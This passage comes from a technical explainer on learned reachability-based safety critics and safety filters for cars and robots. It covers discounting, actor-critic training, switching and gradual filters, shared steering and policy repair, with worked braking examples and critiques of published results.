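- The state with margin 2 has V = 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · (−1) = −0.7.
- The state with margin 6 has V = 0.1 · 6 + 0.9 · (−0.7) = −0.03.
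- The state with margin 10 has V = 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · (−0.03) = +0.973.

The car is three steps from a certain crash and the value is positive. A higher γ corrects the sign:

| Margin now | γ = 0.85 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.87 | +0.973 | −0.79 | −1 |
| 6 | +0.43 | −0.03 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.55 | −0.70 | −0.97 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In this example the first value turns negative once γ exceeds about 0.95. The error is always an overestimate, because the equation mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the true value. An exact solution with γ below 1 can therefore misclassify a doomed state as safe, but not the reverse. This is the dangerous kind of error for a recovery policy, since a safety filter that relies on such values will let the car drive into states from which it cannot recover.

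The right γ also depends on the length of a time step, so an engineer who speeds up the control loop has to raise γ as well. The car in the earlier example travels at 20 m/s, 20 metres behind a stopped lorry, and can brake at 8 m/s². Its true value is −5. If the controller acts ten times a second, γ = 0.99 gives −2.9, which has the correct sign. If it acts fifty times a second, the same γ gives +2.9, which has the wrong sign.

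Chen and colleagues, following Fisac and colleagues, start training at γ = 0.85 and raise it to 1. At a low γ, the estimates converge quickly but account for only the next few steps. Each solution is a good starting point for training at the next, higher γ. However, convergence is no longer guaranteed at exactly γ = 1, where an estimate of −3 for the stationary car would again persist, so the last stage of training relies on the network already being close to the right solution.

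*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discount "ad hoc". In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) object that discounting can change what the computed set means. They propose an operator that preserves the zero boundary, and in their numerical experiments it produces the same boundaries as a Hamilton–Jacobi solver.

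### Training the critic and the actor

If the car can choose among only a few actions, a program can try them all in the critic and take the highest value. It cannot do this for a steering angle that varies continuously, so the actor, which is the recovery policy π, supplies the action instead. One round of training in the version of Chen and colleagues goes like this:

1. Let the car take an action u in state x. Store x, u, the margin l(x) and the next state x′.
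2. Draw a batch of stored transitions at random.
3. For each one, compute the action that the recovery policy would take next, u′ = π(x′).
4. Compute the target y = (1 − γ) · l(x) + γ · min{ l(x), Q_old(x′, u′) }, where Q_old is a copy of the critic that changes slowly.
5. Adjust the critic to reduce the average of (Q(x, u) − y)².
6. Adjust the recovery policy so that Q(x, π(x)) rises, using the gradient of Q with respect to the action.
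7. Move the copy a small part of the way towards the current critic, and raise γ according to the schedule.

The slow copy stops the target from shifting with every update to the critic. The stored actions may come from any driver, including the task policy, so ordinary driving also supplies training data. Besides the transitions, the method needs only the margin, which the car has to measure or estimate.

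Until the recovery policy is good, its action in step 3 is worse than the best one. Chen and colleagues point out that this makes the target too low, which errs on the side of caution. But a critic trained this way estimates what this particular recovery policy can achieve. If the policy never learns to countersteer, the critic will class a skid as unrecoverable, even though a skilled driver could recover from it. The zero boundary then marks the feasible set of the recovery policy, which is smaller than the safe set.

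Networks also learn little about states missing from the data. On a simple test problem, Chen and colleagues found that the gradient in step 6 pointed to the correct action throughout the safe set. They obtained no usable values outside that set because their simulator ended each episode at the first failure. A recovery policy should keep braking even when a crash is certain, so engineers have to either let the simulation continue after a failure or specify the braking action separately.

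### How a sum of collision costs differs

Most safety critics in reinforcement learning estimate something else. They assign a cost C of 1 to a failure and 0 to every other state, and learn the expected discounted sum

Q_C(x, u) = expected value of C(x₀) + γ · C(x₁) + γ² · C(x₂) + …

for a car that takes action u and then follows a given policy. Without the discount this is the expected number of failures under that policy, or the probability of failure if the episode ends at the first one. The safety value records the worst margin ahead under the safest driving.

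For the doomed car with γ = 0.9, the cost critic's value is 0.9³ = 0.73 if the episode ends at the crash. A certain crash 20 steps away would give a value of 0.12, the same as a 12 per cent chance of crashing immediately with no risk afterwards. Because the value combines how soon a failure will happen with how likely it is, an engineer has to find a suitable cut-off by experiment, whereas the safety value has a natural cut-off at zero.

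A high cost under the task policy means that the task policy will probably crash, but it doesn't show whether a different policy could still save the car. Cost signals are also sparse. If the policy avoids failure from every safe state, all those states have a cost of zero, whether the car is one metre from the wall or fifty.

Summing costs has an advantage when events are random. Suppose a gust leaves the car with a safety value of −5 one time in a hundred, and the value is +5 otherwise. A safety critic trained on these outcomes learns their average, +4.9, so the state looks safe. A cost critic would learn a failure probability of about one per cent, which an engineer can compare with an acceptable rate. For the reachability method to cover the worst gust, gusts have to be chosen deliberately during training, as in the adversarial version below.

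Hsu and colleagues compared training on summed costs with training on the worst margin, using a point that moves steadily upwards and has to steer past obstacles into a target box. Training on summed costs worked well only when the collision penalty was high enough, and even then the paths often passed close to the obstacles. In a second layout, the policies trained this way failed to get round two thin obstacles from the central region. A policy trained on the worst margin was right almost everywhere and had no penalty to tune. The objective may not account for the whole difference, because in the first layout the discount factor was 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for the margin.

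### The 2021 comparison of learning rules

Chen and colleagues made a more controlled comparison on two problems with known solutions. The double integrator is a particle that can accelerate in either direction along a line and must stay between −1 and 1, as in the braking example but with a wall at each end. Dubins' car moves at constant speed, controls only its turning rate and must reach a circle.

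Chen and colleagues trained three learning rules on the same state-action pairs, generated by a random policy. The first was the reachability rule. The second, from SQRL (Safety Q-functions for RL), learns the summed cost with the standard update. The third, from the Conservative Safety Critic, adds a term designed to make it overestimate the cost. They searched for good settings for both cost-based rules and averaged results over five random seeds.

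They scored each critic by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen safe state above a randomly chosen unsafe one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They chose AUROC because SQRL's accuracy depended heavily on the cut-off.

| Learning rule | Double integrator | Dubins' car |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| SQRL | Reasonably good | Poor |
| Conservative Safety Critic | Below SQRL | Below SQRL |

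However, the reachability rule learned from the distance to the boundary at every step, while the other two received only a signal for whether a failure had occurred. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a car can measure distances with its sensors, whereas learning from failure signals requires crashes. That is a good practical reason to use the rule, but the experiment cannot separate the benefit of taking a minimum from the benefit of having distances.

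The test was also easier than training a recovery policy. Chen and colleagues gave every rule the known optimal controller for the next action, so no actor had to learn. Dubins' car had to reach a place rather than avoid one. AUROC measures only ranking, so a critic can score 1 even if its zero boundary is in the wrong place, which is the error that a low γ causes. Their plots of the learned values against the exact ones show only small differences, which suggests that the boundary was about right here. Their racing system, which learns the same kind of value from camera images, is a harder test, discussed later.

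### Adding a place to reach

A car can often satisfy an avoid-only objective by standing still, even in the middle of a motorway. Hsu and colleagues therefore extended the equation to problems in which the car has to reach a target and avoid failure on the way. Let r(x) be a second function that is zero or positive inside the target and negative outside it. In the sign convention used here, their discounted equation is

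V(x) = (1 − γ) · min{ l(x), r(x) } + γ · min { l(x), max{ r(x), max over u of V(x′) } }

The inner maximum counts arrival whether the car is at the target now or reaches it later. The minimum with l(x) then accounts for any failure along the way, so without the discount, V is zero or more only if the car can reach the target without failing first.

Failures after the car reaches the target don't count, so the target needs to be chosen carefully. Suppose an engineer defines it as any speed of 10 m/s or less. The car 20 metres behind the lorry slows from 20 to 10 m/s in 18.75 metres, which counts as success, but then hits the lorry at about 9 m/s. A recovery policy needs a target from which the car can stay safe, such as the feasible set of the task policy. Hirsch and colleagues also note that a pure avoid task is not a special case of a reach-avoid task, so the older equation is still needed.

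The discount here errs in the other direction. If the drive ends before the car arrives, the result is negative, so a possible early end lowers the value. For example, a car may be well clear of all obstacles and have target function values of −10, −6, −2 and then +1. With γ = 0.9, its first value is −0.973, the negative of the doomed car's, although it will arrive in three steps. Hsu and colleagues prove that the computed set of successful states is always contained in the true set and grows towards it as γ approaches 1.

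The proof applies to exact solutions. Hsu and colleagues also measured how often their trained networks predicted success when the learned policy failed. This false-success rate was 6.6 and 7.9 per cent for two versions of Dubins' car and 20 per cent for a simulated lunar lander with six state variables. The direction of the discount's error therefore gives little protection once a network approximates the value. For Dubins' car, they removed the false successes by simulating the learned policy forward from each state instead of relying on the critic, but this check is only as accurate as the simulator.

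### Training against an adversary

To cover the worst disturbance rather than an average one, training has to bring back the second player of the original game. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the undiscounted version with a critic that also takes the disturbance w as an input:

Q(x, u, w) = min { l(x), V(x′) },  V(x) = max over u, min over w, of Q(x, u, w)

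Here x′ depends on both u and w.

The min over w raises the same difficulty as the max over u, because a program cannot try every disturbance. ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac published in 2023, addresses this with a second actor. The first actor learns to drive in ways that raise the critic's value, while the second, an adversary, learns to choose disturbances that lower it. The critic learns from the outcomes when both act. Oh and colleagues used adversarial reinforcement learning to train policies for a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables.

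The resulting value accounts for the worst disturbance only if the adversary has found it. Hsu and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a game between two Dubins' cars, in which an attacker tries to reach a target and a defender tries to catch it. They took starting states from which the trained attacker beat the trained defender, then searched 59,049 other sequences of defender actions. In 33 per cent of these states, the search found a sequence that stopped the attacker. If the defender represents the disturbance, a third of the states that appeared safe were not.

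Training can also become unstable. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) describes a moving-target problem, in which the recovery policy and the adversary adapt to each other while both follow a critic that is also changing. Errors in the critic's estimates then feed into later targets and can accumulate over a long horizon.

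### Probing actions instead of training an adversary

Feng and colleagues' own method, from September 2026, works backwards from V = l at the end of a fixed horizon, as a grid solver does. The network therefore has a correct starting point, and the equation needs no discount. They divide the horizon into windows, train a network for the last window, freeze it, and use it as the starting point for the preceding window.

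The safest control is often all-or-nothing, so the program looks for the best control and the worst disturbance only at their limits. For each control, it simulates one step at the lower limit and one at the upper limit, then compares the values of the two resulting states. In the braking example with a 30-metre gap, full braking for 0.1 seconds leaves V at +5 and coasting lowers it to +3, so the program selects full braking. It chooses each disturbance the same way, but takes the limit with the lower value. The method is gradient-free in the sense that it never computes the gradient of V with respect to the state, which networks often represent badly near a crease.

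A policy network then learns to imitate the selected actions, with less weight on those chosen by a narrow margin. This is supervised learning, so the recovery policy and the adversary no longer have to keep adapting to each other's changes. The value network trains on an even mix of one-step targets from the selected actions and longer simulations of the learned policy. Before freezing a window, Feng and colleagues correct its values against further simulations, with extra weight on states that the network had rated safe but that proved unsafe in simulation.

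They tested the method on two cars that must pass a stranded vehicle through a narrow gap within 8 seconds, and on a quadrotor that must fly through a gate. The reinforcement-learning method in the comparison was Hsu and colleagues' reach-avoid training for the cars and ISAACS for the quadrotor. DeepReachMPC trains a network to satisfy the continuous-time equation directly.

| Method | Cars: successful runs | Quadrotor: successful runs | Quadrotor: states called safe |
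|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReachMPC | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.5% | 0.0% | 67.7% |
| Gradient-free method | 99.7% | 4.8% | 3.7% |

The quadrotor's success rate is low for every method because no policy could succeed from most of the random starting states. The ISAACS critic classified two thirds of all states as safe, although its policy failed in every run. Feng and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, using the published code and their own tuning, so the size of the gap needs independent confirmation.

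They also replaced the probing step with conventional policy-gradient training on the same two-car problem. The success rate fell to between 81 and 92 per cent, depending on the settings, still far above the older method's 3.5 per cent. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from the rest of the design, such as working backwards from a known endpoint, and a smaller part from the probing.

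Recorded driving is not enough for this method, because the program has to place a simulator in any state it chooses and try several actions from there. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling the entire state space works poorly for problems with many dimensions and physical contact. The controls and disturbances must also enter the dynamics linearly. Tyre forces do not depend linearly on the steering angle, but an engineer can satisfy the condition by letting the policy control how fast the steering angle and drive force change, as Feng and colleagues do with steering in a racing test from overhead images. Even then, because the policy can only choose all-or-nothing actions, it does not converge exactly to the best policy in discrete time. For example, a car that needs half braking for one step can only alternate between full braking and none.

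## Using the learned safety value to control the car

A trained safety critic estimates how safe an action is, but an engineer still has to decide how that estimate should affect the steering and brakes. In one common design, the critic runs in the car, and a separate recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose safety value is too low. In another, the engineer uses the safety value as a constraint while training a single policy, which then drives without switching to a recovery policy.

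### Two policies and a switch

The two-policy design repeats this loop at every control step:

1. Measure the state x.
2. Compute the action u_task that the task policy proposes.
3. Compute Q(x, u_task), the estimated safety value after that action.
4. If Q(x, u_task) is at least ε, a threshold that the engineer sets, apply u_task.
5. If it is lower, apply the recovery policy's action instead.

With an exact critic, ε could be zero. The loop has to check the proposed action as well as the current state. If the car from the earlier examples is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry with a safety value of +1, and the task policy proposes to coast for a tenth of a second, a check on V alone would allow this because the current state is still safe. But coasting would reduce the safety value by two metres, so Q is −1 and the recovery policy has to brake now.

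*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) used such a loop to let robots learn new tasks with fewer accidents. Its critic, a cost critic of the kind described earlier, estimates the discounted probability of failure when the two policies and the switch control the robot together. The recovery policy takes over when this estimate exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1.

A reachability critic estimates safety as if the recovery policy keeps control from the next step onwards. Thananjeyan and colleagues' critic also accounts for what happens after the task policy regains control, so an engineer who replaces the task policy must also retrain the critic.

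The three networks learn from different records:

| Network | Data before the robot starts | Data while it runs | Action stored with each transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Transitions that include failures | All transitions, with a failure signal | The action applied |
| Recovery policy | The same | The same | The action applied |
| Task policy | None, or demonstrations of the task | All transitions, with the task reward | The action that the task policy proposed |

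The difference in the last column matters when the recovery policy steps in. Suppose the task policy proposes to accelerate towards a wall and the recovery policy brakes. The program should store acceleration as the action, so that training links the proposal to what followed, a slower car and little reward. If it stored braking instead, the task policy would get no feedback on its own proposal and might keep repeating it. Thananjeyan and colleagues found this relabelling critical for good performance. But the stored data never contain the crash that the proposal would have caused, so a task policy trained this way may be unsafe without its filter.

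The early data must contain failures. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately produced them by starting the robot in different places and steering it at the nearest obstacle. On one manipulation task, a thousand recorded transitions were enough.

The Recovery RL paper compared its method with five others that train a single policy for both the task and safety. The six simulated tasks included steering a point through a maze and lifting a block without toppling its neighbours. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of failures over the whole of training, and Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. On a real surgical robot guided by camera images, with three runs per method, it scored about three times higher. Four of the five competing methods had the same pretrained critic, so this is good evidence that a separate recovery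 policy was the better way to use it. However, none of the tasks involved a vehicle at speed, and the score counts failures during training, not those of the finished policy.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a failure occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy had acted too late or chosen the wrong action. On the block-lifting tasks, a recovery policy trained directly on the critic did much worse than a planner that tried out actions in a learned model and scored them with the critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

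### One policy trained under a constraint

Jiang and colleagues train a single steering policy for emergency avoidance on slippery roads, using the margin that combines collision and stability. They first learn the safe set from recorded driving. Five professional test drivers made more than 300 attempts to avoid a stationary obstacle in a production car, from various speeds and distances. About 35 per cent of the trajectories ended in a collision. Mirroring and shifting the recordings brought the total to about 4.4 million transitions.

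Training on recordings alone makes it hard to find the best next action, because the network may assign too high a safety value to an action that no driver tried, and no new experience will correct the error. Jiang and colleagues therefore fit V only to the values of recorded actions. Actions safer than the current estimate get a weight of 0.8 and less safe ones get 0.2, which pulls V towards the best action in the data.

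The result depends on how often the drivers found that action. If half the recorded actions in a state have a value of +5 and half have −5, this weighting gives V = +3. If only one in ten has +5, V is −1.9, and the state counts as unsafe even though a driver found a way out of it. The training also involves no adversary, so the learned set reflects the average surface of the test track, although the equation Jiang and colleagues start from includes a worst case.

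They then turn the safety value into a cost. In the sign convention used here, with V negative for unsafe states, it is

c = 0 if V ≥ 0;  c = −V/s if −s < V < 0;  c = 1 if V ≤ −s

where the constant s sets how quickly the cost rises outside the safe set. The policy trains in simulation to earn as much reward as possible while the expected discounted sum of c stays at or below a limit d. The reward favours staying near the middle of the road, keeping straight and steering smoothly, with a bonus for reaching a point beyond the obstacle and penalties for hitting it or leaving the road.

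A Lagrange multiplier, λ, combines the two aims into a single objective:

expected reward − λ · (expected cost − d)

If λ is too small, the policy's cost exceeds the limit, and if it is too large, the policy loses reward without becoming safer. The usual method gradually raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below, so λ lags behind changes in the policy. It is still low when the policy first becomes dangerous and still high after the danger has passed, so training can swing between too little caution and too much.

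Jiang and colleagues instead adjust λ with a PID controller, a standard tool that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. The proportional term follows the cost's current excess over the limit, the integral term follows the accumulated excess, and the derivative term responds when the cost is rising. So λ can increase as soon as the cost starts to rise, and it can fall soon after the excess disappears.

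### What the tests of the constrained policy found

In the simulated test, the obstacle stood 40 metres ahead on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3. The car had to pass it and reach a point 80 metres from the start, without leaving the road or turning too far off its heading. The policy controlled only the steering, and a separate controller regulated the speed. Jiang and colleagues averaged the results over ten random seeds:

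| Training method | Avoided the obstacle | Reached the target | Lowest safety value | Mean steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost from the safety value, PID-controlled λ | 100% | 100% | +0.019 | 0.093 rad |
| Cost from the present margin, PID-controlled λ | 100% | 70% | +0.001 | 0.103 rad |
| Cost from the safety value, ordinary update of λ | 100% | 90% | +0.017 | 0.115 rad |

Every method avoided the obstacle, so the test gives no evidence that the safety value prevents collisions that the present margin would allow. The methods differed in whether they regained control of the car afterwards, which is when a swerve on a slippery road often goes wrong. If each seed supplied one run, the 70 per cent figure means three failures in ten, and all three would fall in that group by chance about one time in ten. The fourth column also favours the policies trained on the safety value, because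 the same network supplied both their cost and the score.

Jiang and colleagues then ran the full method in the production car at about 15 m/s, on a surface with a friction coefficient of about 0.3 and with electronic stability control off. The baseline planner assesses the surrounding risks, uses that assessment to compute a collision-free path, and follows the path with model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the next few moments of driving.

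| Measure | Learned policy | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Peak sideways speed | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Peak yaw rate | 15.5°/s | 32.1°/s |
| Peak steering angle | 4.96° | 11.25° |
| Mean steering rate | 5.14°/s | 9.10°/s |
| Lowest safety value | +0.031 | +0.022 |

The learned policy's smallest collision margin was about 10 per cent larger than the planner's, and its smallest stability margin was about 55 per cent larger. The planner needed a sharp correction after passing the obstacle, and the car began to rotate again. The learned policy halved the rotation with less than half the steering, which is a substantial improvement for one manoeuvre. But Jiang and colleagues show only one trajectory for each method and don't say how many runs they did. They also didn't test the other two training methods in the car, so the improvement over the planner could come from learning in general rather than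 from reachability.

### What a limit on average cost leaves open

Jiang and colleagues set the limit d to 1.0 and the discount factor for the cost to 0.99. Each step can cost at most 1. Suppose that in one run out of ten the policy spends its first ten steps at full cost and then crashes, while the other nine runs cost nothing. The bad run has a discounted cost of 9.6, so the average is 0.96 and the policy meets the constraint. The crash helps it do so by ending the run before more cost accumulates. The reward penalises the collision, but that penalty is also averaged over runs.

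The constraint also applies only during training. In the car, nothing compares the policy's next action with the safety value, so there is no further check if an emergency differs from those in the simulator. Setting d to zero would close the gap in theory, but because the cost is never negative, the accumulated excess could never fall. λ would then keep rising until the policy avoided every state with a positive cost or stopped making progress.

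A single policy avoids handover errors and can learn a smooth manoeuvre from the first steering movement to the return to the lane. But it can't protect an existing task policy, and it must be retrained for each new task. SQRL, one of the methods that Thananjeyan and colleagues compared, combines the designs by training with a multiplier and rejecting actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

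### How switching goes wrong

If the critic overestimates the safety value, or ε is too small to absorb ordinary errors, the recovery policy may take over too late to save the car. Oh and colleagues measured the effect of late takeover on their simulated four-legged robot while an adversary pushed it with up to 50 newtons of force. With a switch at a threshold of zero, the robot avoided failure in 38 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 16 per cent without any filter. They explain that intervening at the last minute makes approximation errors more harmful because no room remains to correct them.

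A needless takeover replaces an action that would have been safe. It slows the car, can surprise a following driver, and makes engineers distrust the filter. Rapid alternation between the two policies, or chattering, happens when the recovery policy improves the situation just enough to return control to the task policy. For example, the task policy steers towards the road edge, the recovery policy steers away, the value rises above ε, and a tenth of a second later the task policy steers back towards the edge. Oh and colleagues' robot made little forward progress because of chattering.

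A car keeps moving while its controller computes, so every decision is slightly out of date. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, logged the computing time of a controller that has 10 milliseconds per step. It took 4.91 milliseconds on average and 8.79 at worst. In the worst case, a car at their test speed of 12.5 m/s travels 11 centimetres before the computation finishes. The slowest step matters more than the average, because a missed deadline in an emergency is just as harmful when such misses are rare.

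To tell these faults apart, a driving log has to record the proposed and applied actions, the estimated safety value, the policy in control, and the times of the sensor reading and the command.

| Fault | What appears in the log |
|---|---|
| Late takeover | The recovery policy is already braking or steering at its limit, and the safety value keeps falling until the failure |
| Needless takeover | The margin stays large throughout, and a simulation of the task policy from the same state ends safely |
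| Rapid alternation | Control changes hands every few steps, the commands jump each time, and the safety value hovers around ε |
| Computing delay | The command changes well after the sensor reading whose value first fell below ε |

If a failure occurs while the task policy is in control and the estimated value is above ε, the switch worked as designed and the critic's estimate was wrong. Raising ε may hide this error without correcting it.

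A larger threshold prevents late takeovers at the price of more needless ones. Suppose the critic overestimates the safety value by 3 metres and the filter takes 0.1 seconds to act. One task policy coasts towards the stopped lorry at 20 m/s and never brakes. Another, more careful one starts braking at 6 m/s² when the gap is 35 metres, and would stop 1.7 metres short by itself. The recovery policy brakes at 8 m/s². If the filter compares the estimated value of the present state with ε, the outcomes are:

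| Threshold ε | Coasting task policy | Careful task policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | Car hits the lorry at 9 m/s | Stops by itself |
| 6 m | Car stops 1 m short | Filter takes over at 8 m/s |
| 10 m | Car stops 5 m short | Filter takes over at 16 m/s |
| 15 m | Car stops 10 m short | Filter takes over before it brakes |

No single threshold ε works for both policies, because the coasting policy needs at least 5 metres and the careful one needs no more than 4.7. The delay causes this conflict. If it were half as long, any threshold between 4 and 4.7 metres would suit both. The engineer can correct a constant error in the critic by adding the same amount to ε, but no single value of ε can offset errors that vary from state to state, so these cause the same difficulty as the delay.

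A threshold is specific to a critic, a speed range and a computer, so the margins of 4.2 and 3.0 metres in Chen and colleagues' racing system cannot simply carry over to another car. A larger threshold also does little to stop control from switching rapidly back and forth, because the switching continues farther from the danger. A better remedy is to return control only at a higher safety value than the one that triggered the takeover, as Guan and Li do in their method for repairing an existing policy. A wider gap between the two values makes switches less frequent, but it also keeps the recovery policy driving for longer after it is no longer needed.

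### Changing the action gradually

Another remedy is to limit how fast the safety value may fall. At each step, the filter chooses the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ (1 − α) · V(x)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. This is a control barrier function condition, named after a family of safety methods in control theory. With α = 0.1, the safety value may fall by at most a tenth in one step.

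In the earlier example, the car coasts at 20 m/s, with ten steps a second and a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s². Coasting reduces the safety value V by 2 metres per step, so the filter doesn't intervene while V is above 20. It requires a deceleration of 4 m/s² at V = 10, 6 at V = 5, and 7.6 at V = 1. The braking builds up smoothly, but it begins when the lorry is 45 metres away. With an exact critic and no delay, a switch would not need to brake until the lorry was about 27 metres away. A gradual filter with a small α therefore makes many small, early changes, some of them needless. With α = 1, the filter intervenes only when an action would make the safety value negative.

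Most filters of this kind need the car's equations of motion to predict the next safety value. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) avoids this by testing each candidate action with the learned critic. With an exact critic, the filter can always find a permitted action inside the safe set, because the recovery policy's own action keeps the safety value from falling. A learned critic does not guarantee this, so the software still needs a rule for when every action fails the test.

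On the four-legged robot, Oh and colleagues found that the gradual filter prevented failure in all 50 trials, while the switch prevented it in 38 per cent. The gradual filter also changed the task policy's actions less. However, the test favoured the gradual filter because its safety condition used the same learned adversary that pushed the robot, so it anticipated the pushes. The switch was also at a disadvantage because its threshold was zero, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference a sensible margin would have removed.

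Abrupt takeovers cause another problem when the task policy is a person. A driver who does not expect the car to brake or steer may resist the correction or misunderstand what the car is doing. Oh and colleagues tested their motorsport filter with 83 people in a detailed racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Inexperienced drivers often brake too late at a hairpin and run off the track, for example, so the filter adds the missing braking and steering.

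The gradual filter made driving safer and more satisfying than driving unassisted, without reducing drivers' comfort or sense of control. It was also more comfortable and satisfying than a filter that switches at the last moment, gave drivers a greater sense of control, and was at least as safe. These differences were statistically significant. The study is strong evidence about how drivers experience the two kinds of filter, although people in a simulator don't feel the forces of a real correction or the danger of a real crash.

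### Sharing the steering with a driver

Zhao and colleagues blend the driver's steering with that of a learned policy:

u = w · u_machine + (1 − w) · u_driver

The weight w depends on the current state's safety value, V(x), and on the ratio Q(x, u_driver)/V(x), which compares the driver's action with the best one available. The weight is large only when the car is close to danger and the driver is responding badly. An inattentive driver on an empty road therefore keeps most of the control, as does a driver who is already swerving well. The weight also has a small minimum, so the machine always has some influence.

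Blending the driver's action with the machine's can turn two safe actions into an unsafe one. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, the average steers the car straight at it. The training reduces this risk by penalising the machine for disagreeing with a simulated driver, but does not eliminate it. Zhao and colleagues describe staying out of the unavoidable-collision set as a hard constraint, but the training implements it as a penalty in the reward, so it is open to the same objection as a limit on average cost.

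The reachability method was tested in simulation against ordinary reinforcement learning and a potential-field method, which assigns a higher risk to positions nearer the obstacle. With a poorly responding driver, whose ratio was 0.3, the success rates were 93.4 per cent for the reachability method, 83.7 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 89.2 for the potential field. With a ratio of 0.7, every method succeeded every time, but the reachability method's steering differed least from the driver's, by 17.9 per cent on average, compared with 24.1 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 26.3 for the potential field. The safety value therefore helped most when the driver was doing badly, and otherwise mainly reduced interference with the driver.

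They then tested a full-size electric car at 12.5 m/s, with an obstacle that the system detected 15 metres ahead. With the reachability method, the car travelled 4.5 metres further in six seconds than with the potential-field method because it swerved less widely. In a harder test, the car began to avoid the obstacle only when a crash was nearly inevitable. Two drivers each tried both methods. The car avoided the obstacle in both runs with the reachability method, but scraped it in one of the two runs with the potential-field method. These four runs show that the controller can work when a crash is nearly inevitable, but they cannot establish which method is safer.

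### Adjusting the filter to the task policy's confidence

A fixed threshold or a fixed α applies equally on a familiar straight and an unfamiliar bend. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) vary α with an estimate of how far the task policy can be trusted. The estimate comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the policy's sensor readings. It reconstructs familiar readings well, so a large error suggests that the policy is in unfamiliar conditions. The filter's α ranges from 0.08 at no trust to 0.55 at full trust.

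They tested the idea on F1TENTH, a simulator for small racing cars. The task policy had trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners of at most 85 degrees, and the test tracks had corners of up to 135 degrees, some of them to the right. The filter does not use a learned safety value. It simulates braking to a stop with the wheels straight, fully left or fully right, and takes the clearance along the best of the three as its safety measure. These simulations assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05. For half of the tests, Borquez and Fisac lowered the true friction to 0.6 without changing the filter. Each method drove 60 laps at each friction level:

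| Filter | Crashes, friction 1.05 | Lap time | Crashes, friction 0.6 | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Fixed, α = 0.08 | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Fixed, α = 0.55 | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Varied with confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The filter with α = 0.55 also failed to finish two laps on the slippery track in time. Varying α eliminated that filter's crashes. Compared with the cautious setting of α = 0.08, varying α saved 1.2 seconds a lap on normal friction and 0.5 on low friction, with no difference in crashes. An engineer who can accept laps 2 to 4 per cent slower could therefore use the cautious setting instead. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary and say they need confirmation in broader simulations and on real robots.

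The method also depended on a coincidence in the test. The autoencoder cannot detect friction, but its error rose at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low grip happened to make the filter's predictions wrong at those same corners. On a familiar corner covered in ice, the sensor readings would look normal, so the estimated confidence would stay high and the filter would use its most permissive setting when it should use its most cautious one.

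## Repairing an existing driving policy so that it can recover

A safety filter compensates for the task policy's weaknesses while the car drives but does not remove them. An engineer could instead try to remove them by training the policy further on the situations it handles badly, but this often destroys skills the policy already had. Guan and Li's method, recoverability policy editing, leaves the original network unchanged and adds a correction to its output when the original policy can no longer keep the car safe. The correction stops once the car is back in a state the policy can handle.

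### How retraining damages existing skill

A driving network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that improves its response to one hazard also changes its responses elsewhere. If training never includes ordinary states, it doesn't correct the damage there. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes a robotics model that could already pick up and place an object, but in a new task had to open a drawer first. While learning to open the drawer, the model never reached the object, and it quickly lost the old skill and struggled to regain it.

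*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss for two driving planners in nuPlan, a simulator that Motional built from recordings of human driving in four cities. Each planner was trained on seven groups of new recordings, one after another, and tested on the same 56 scenarios before and after. To pass, the car had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area, drive in the right direction and make some progress.

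| Planner | What the training changed | Passed before | Passes lost | Passes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | All weights | 32 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF | Small added modules | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| PlanTF | Added modules, with replay of earlier groups | 32 | 9 | 5 |
| Diffusion Planner | All weights | 48 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Small added modules | 48 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Added modules, with replay of earlier groups | 48 | 1 | 2 |

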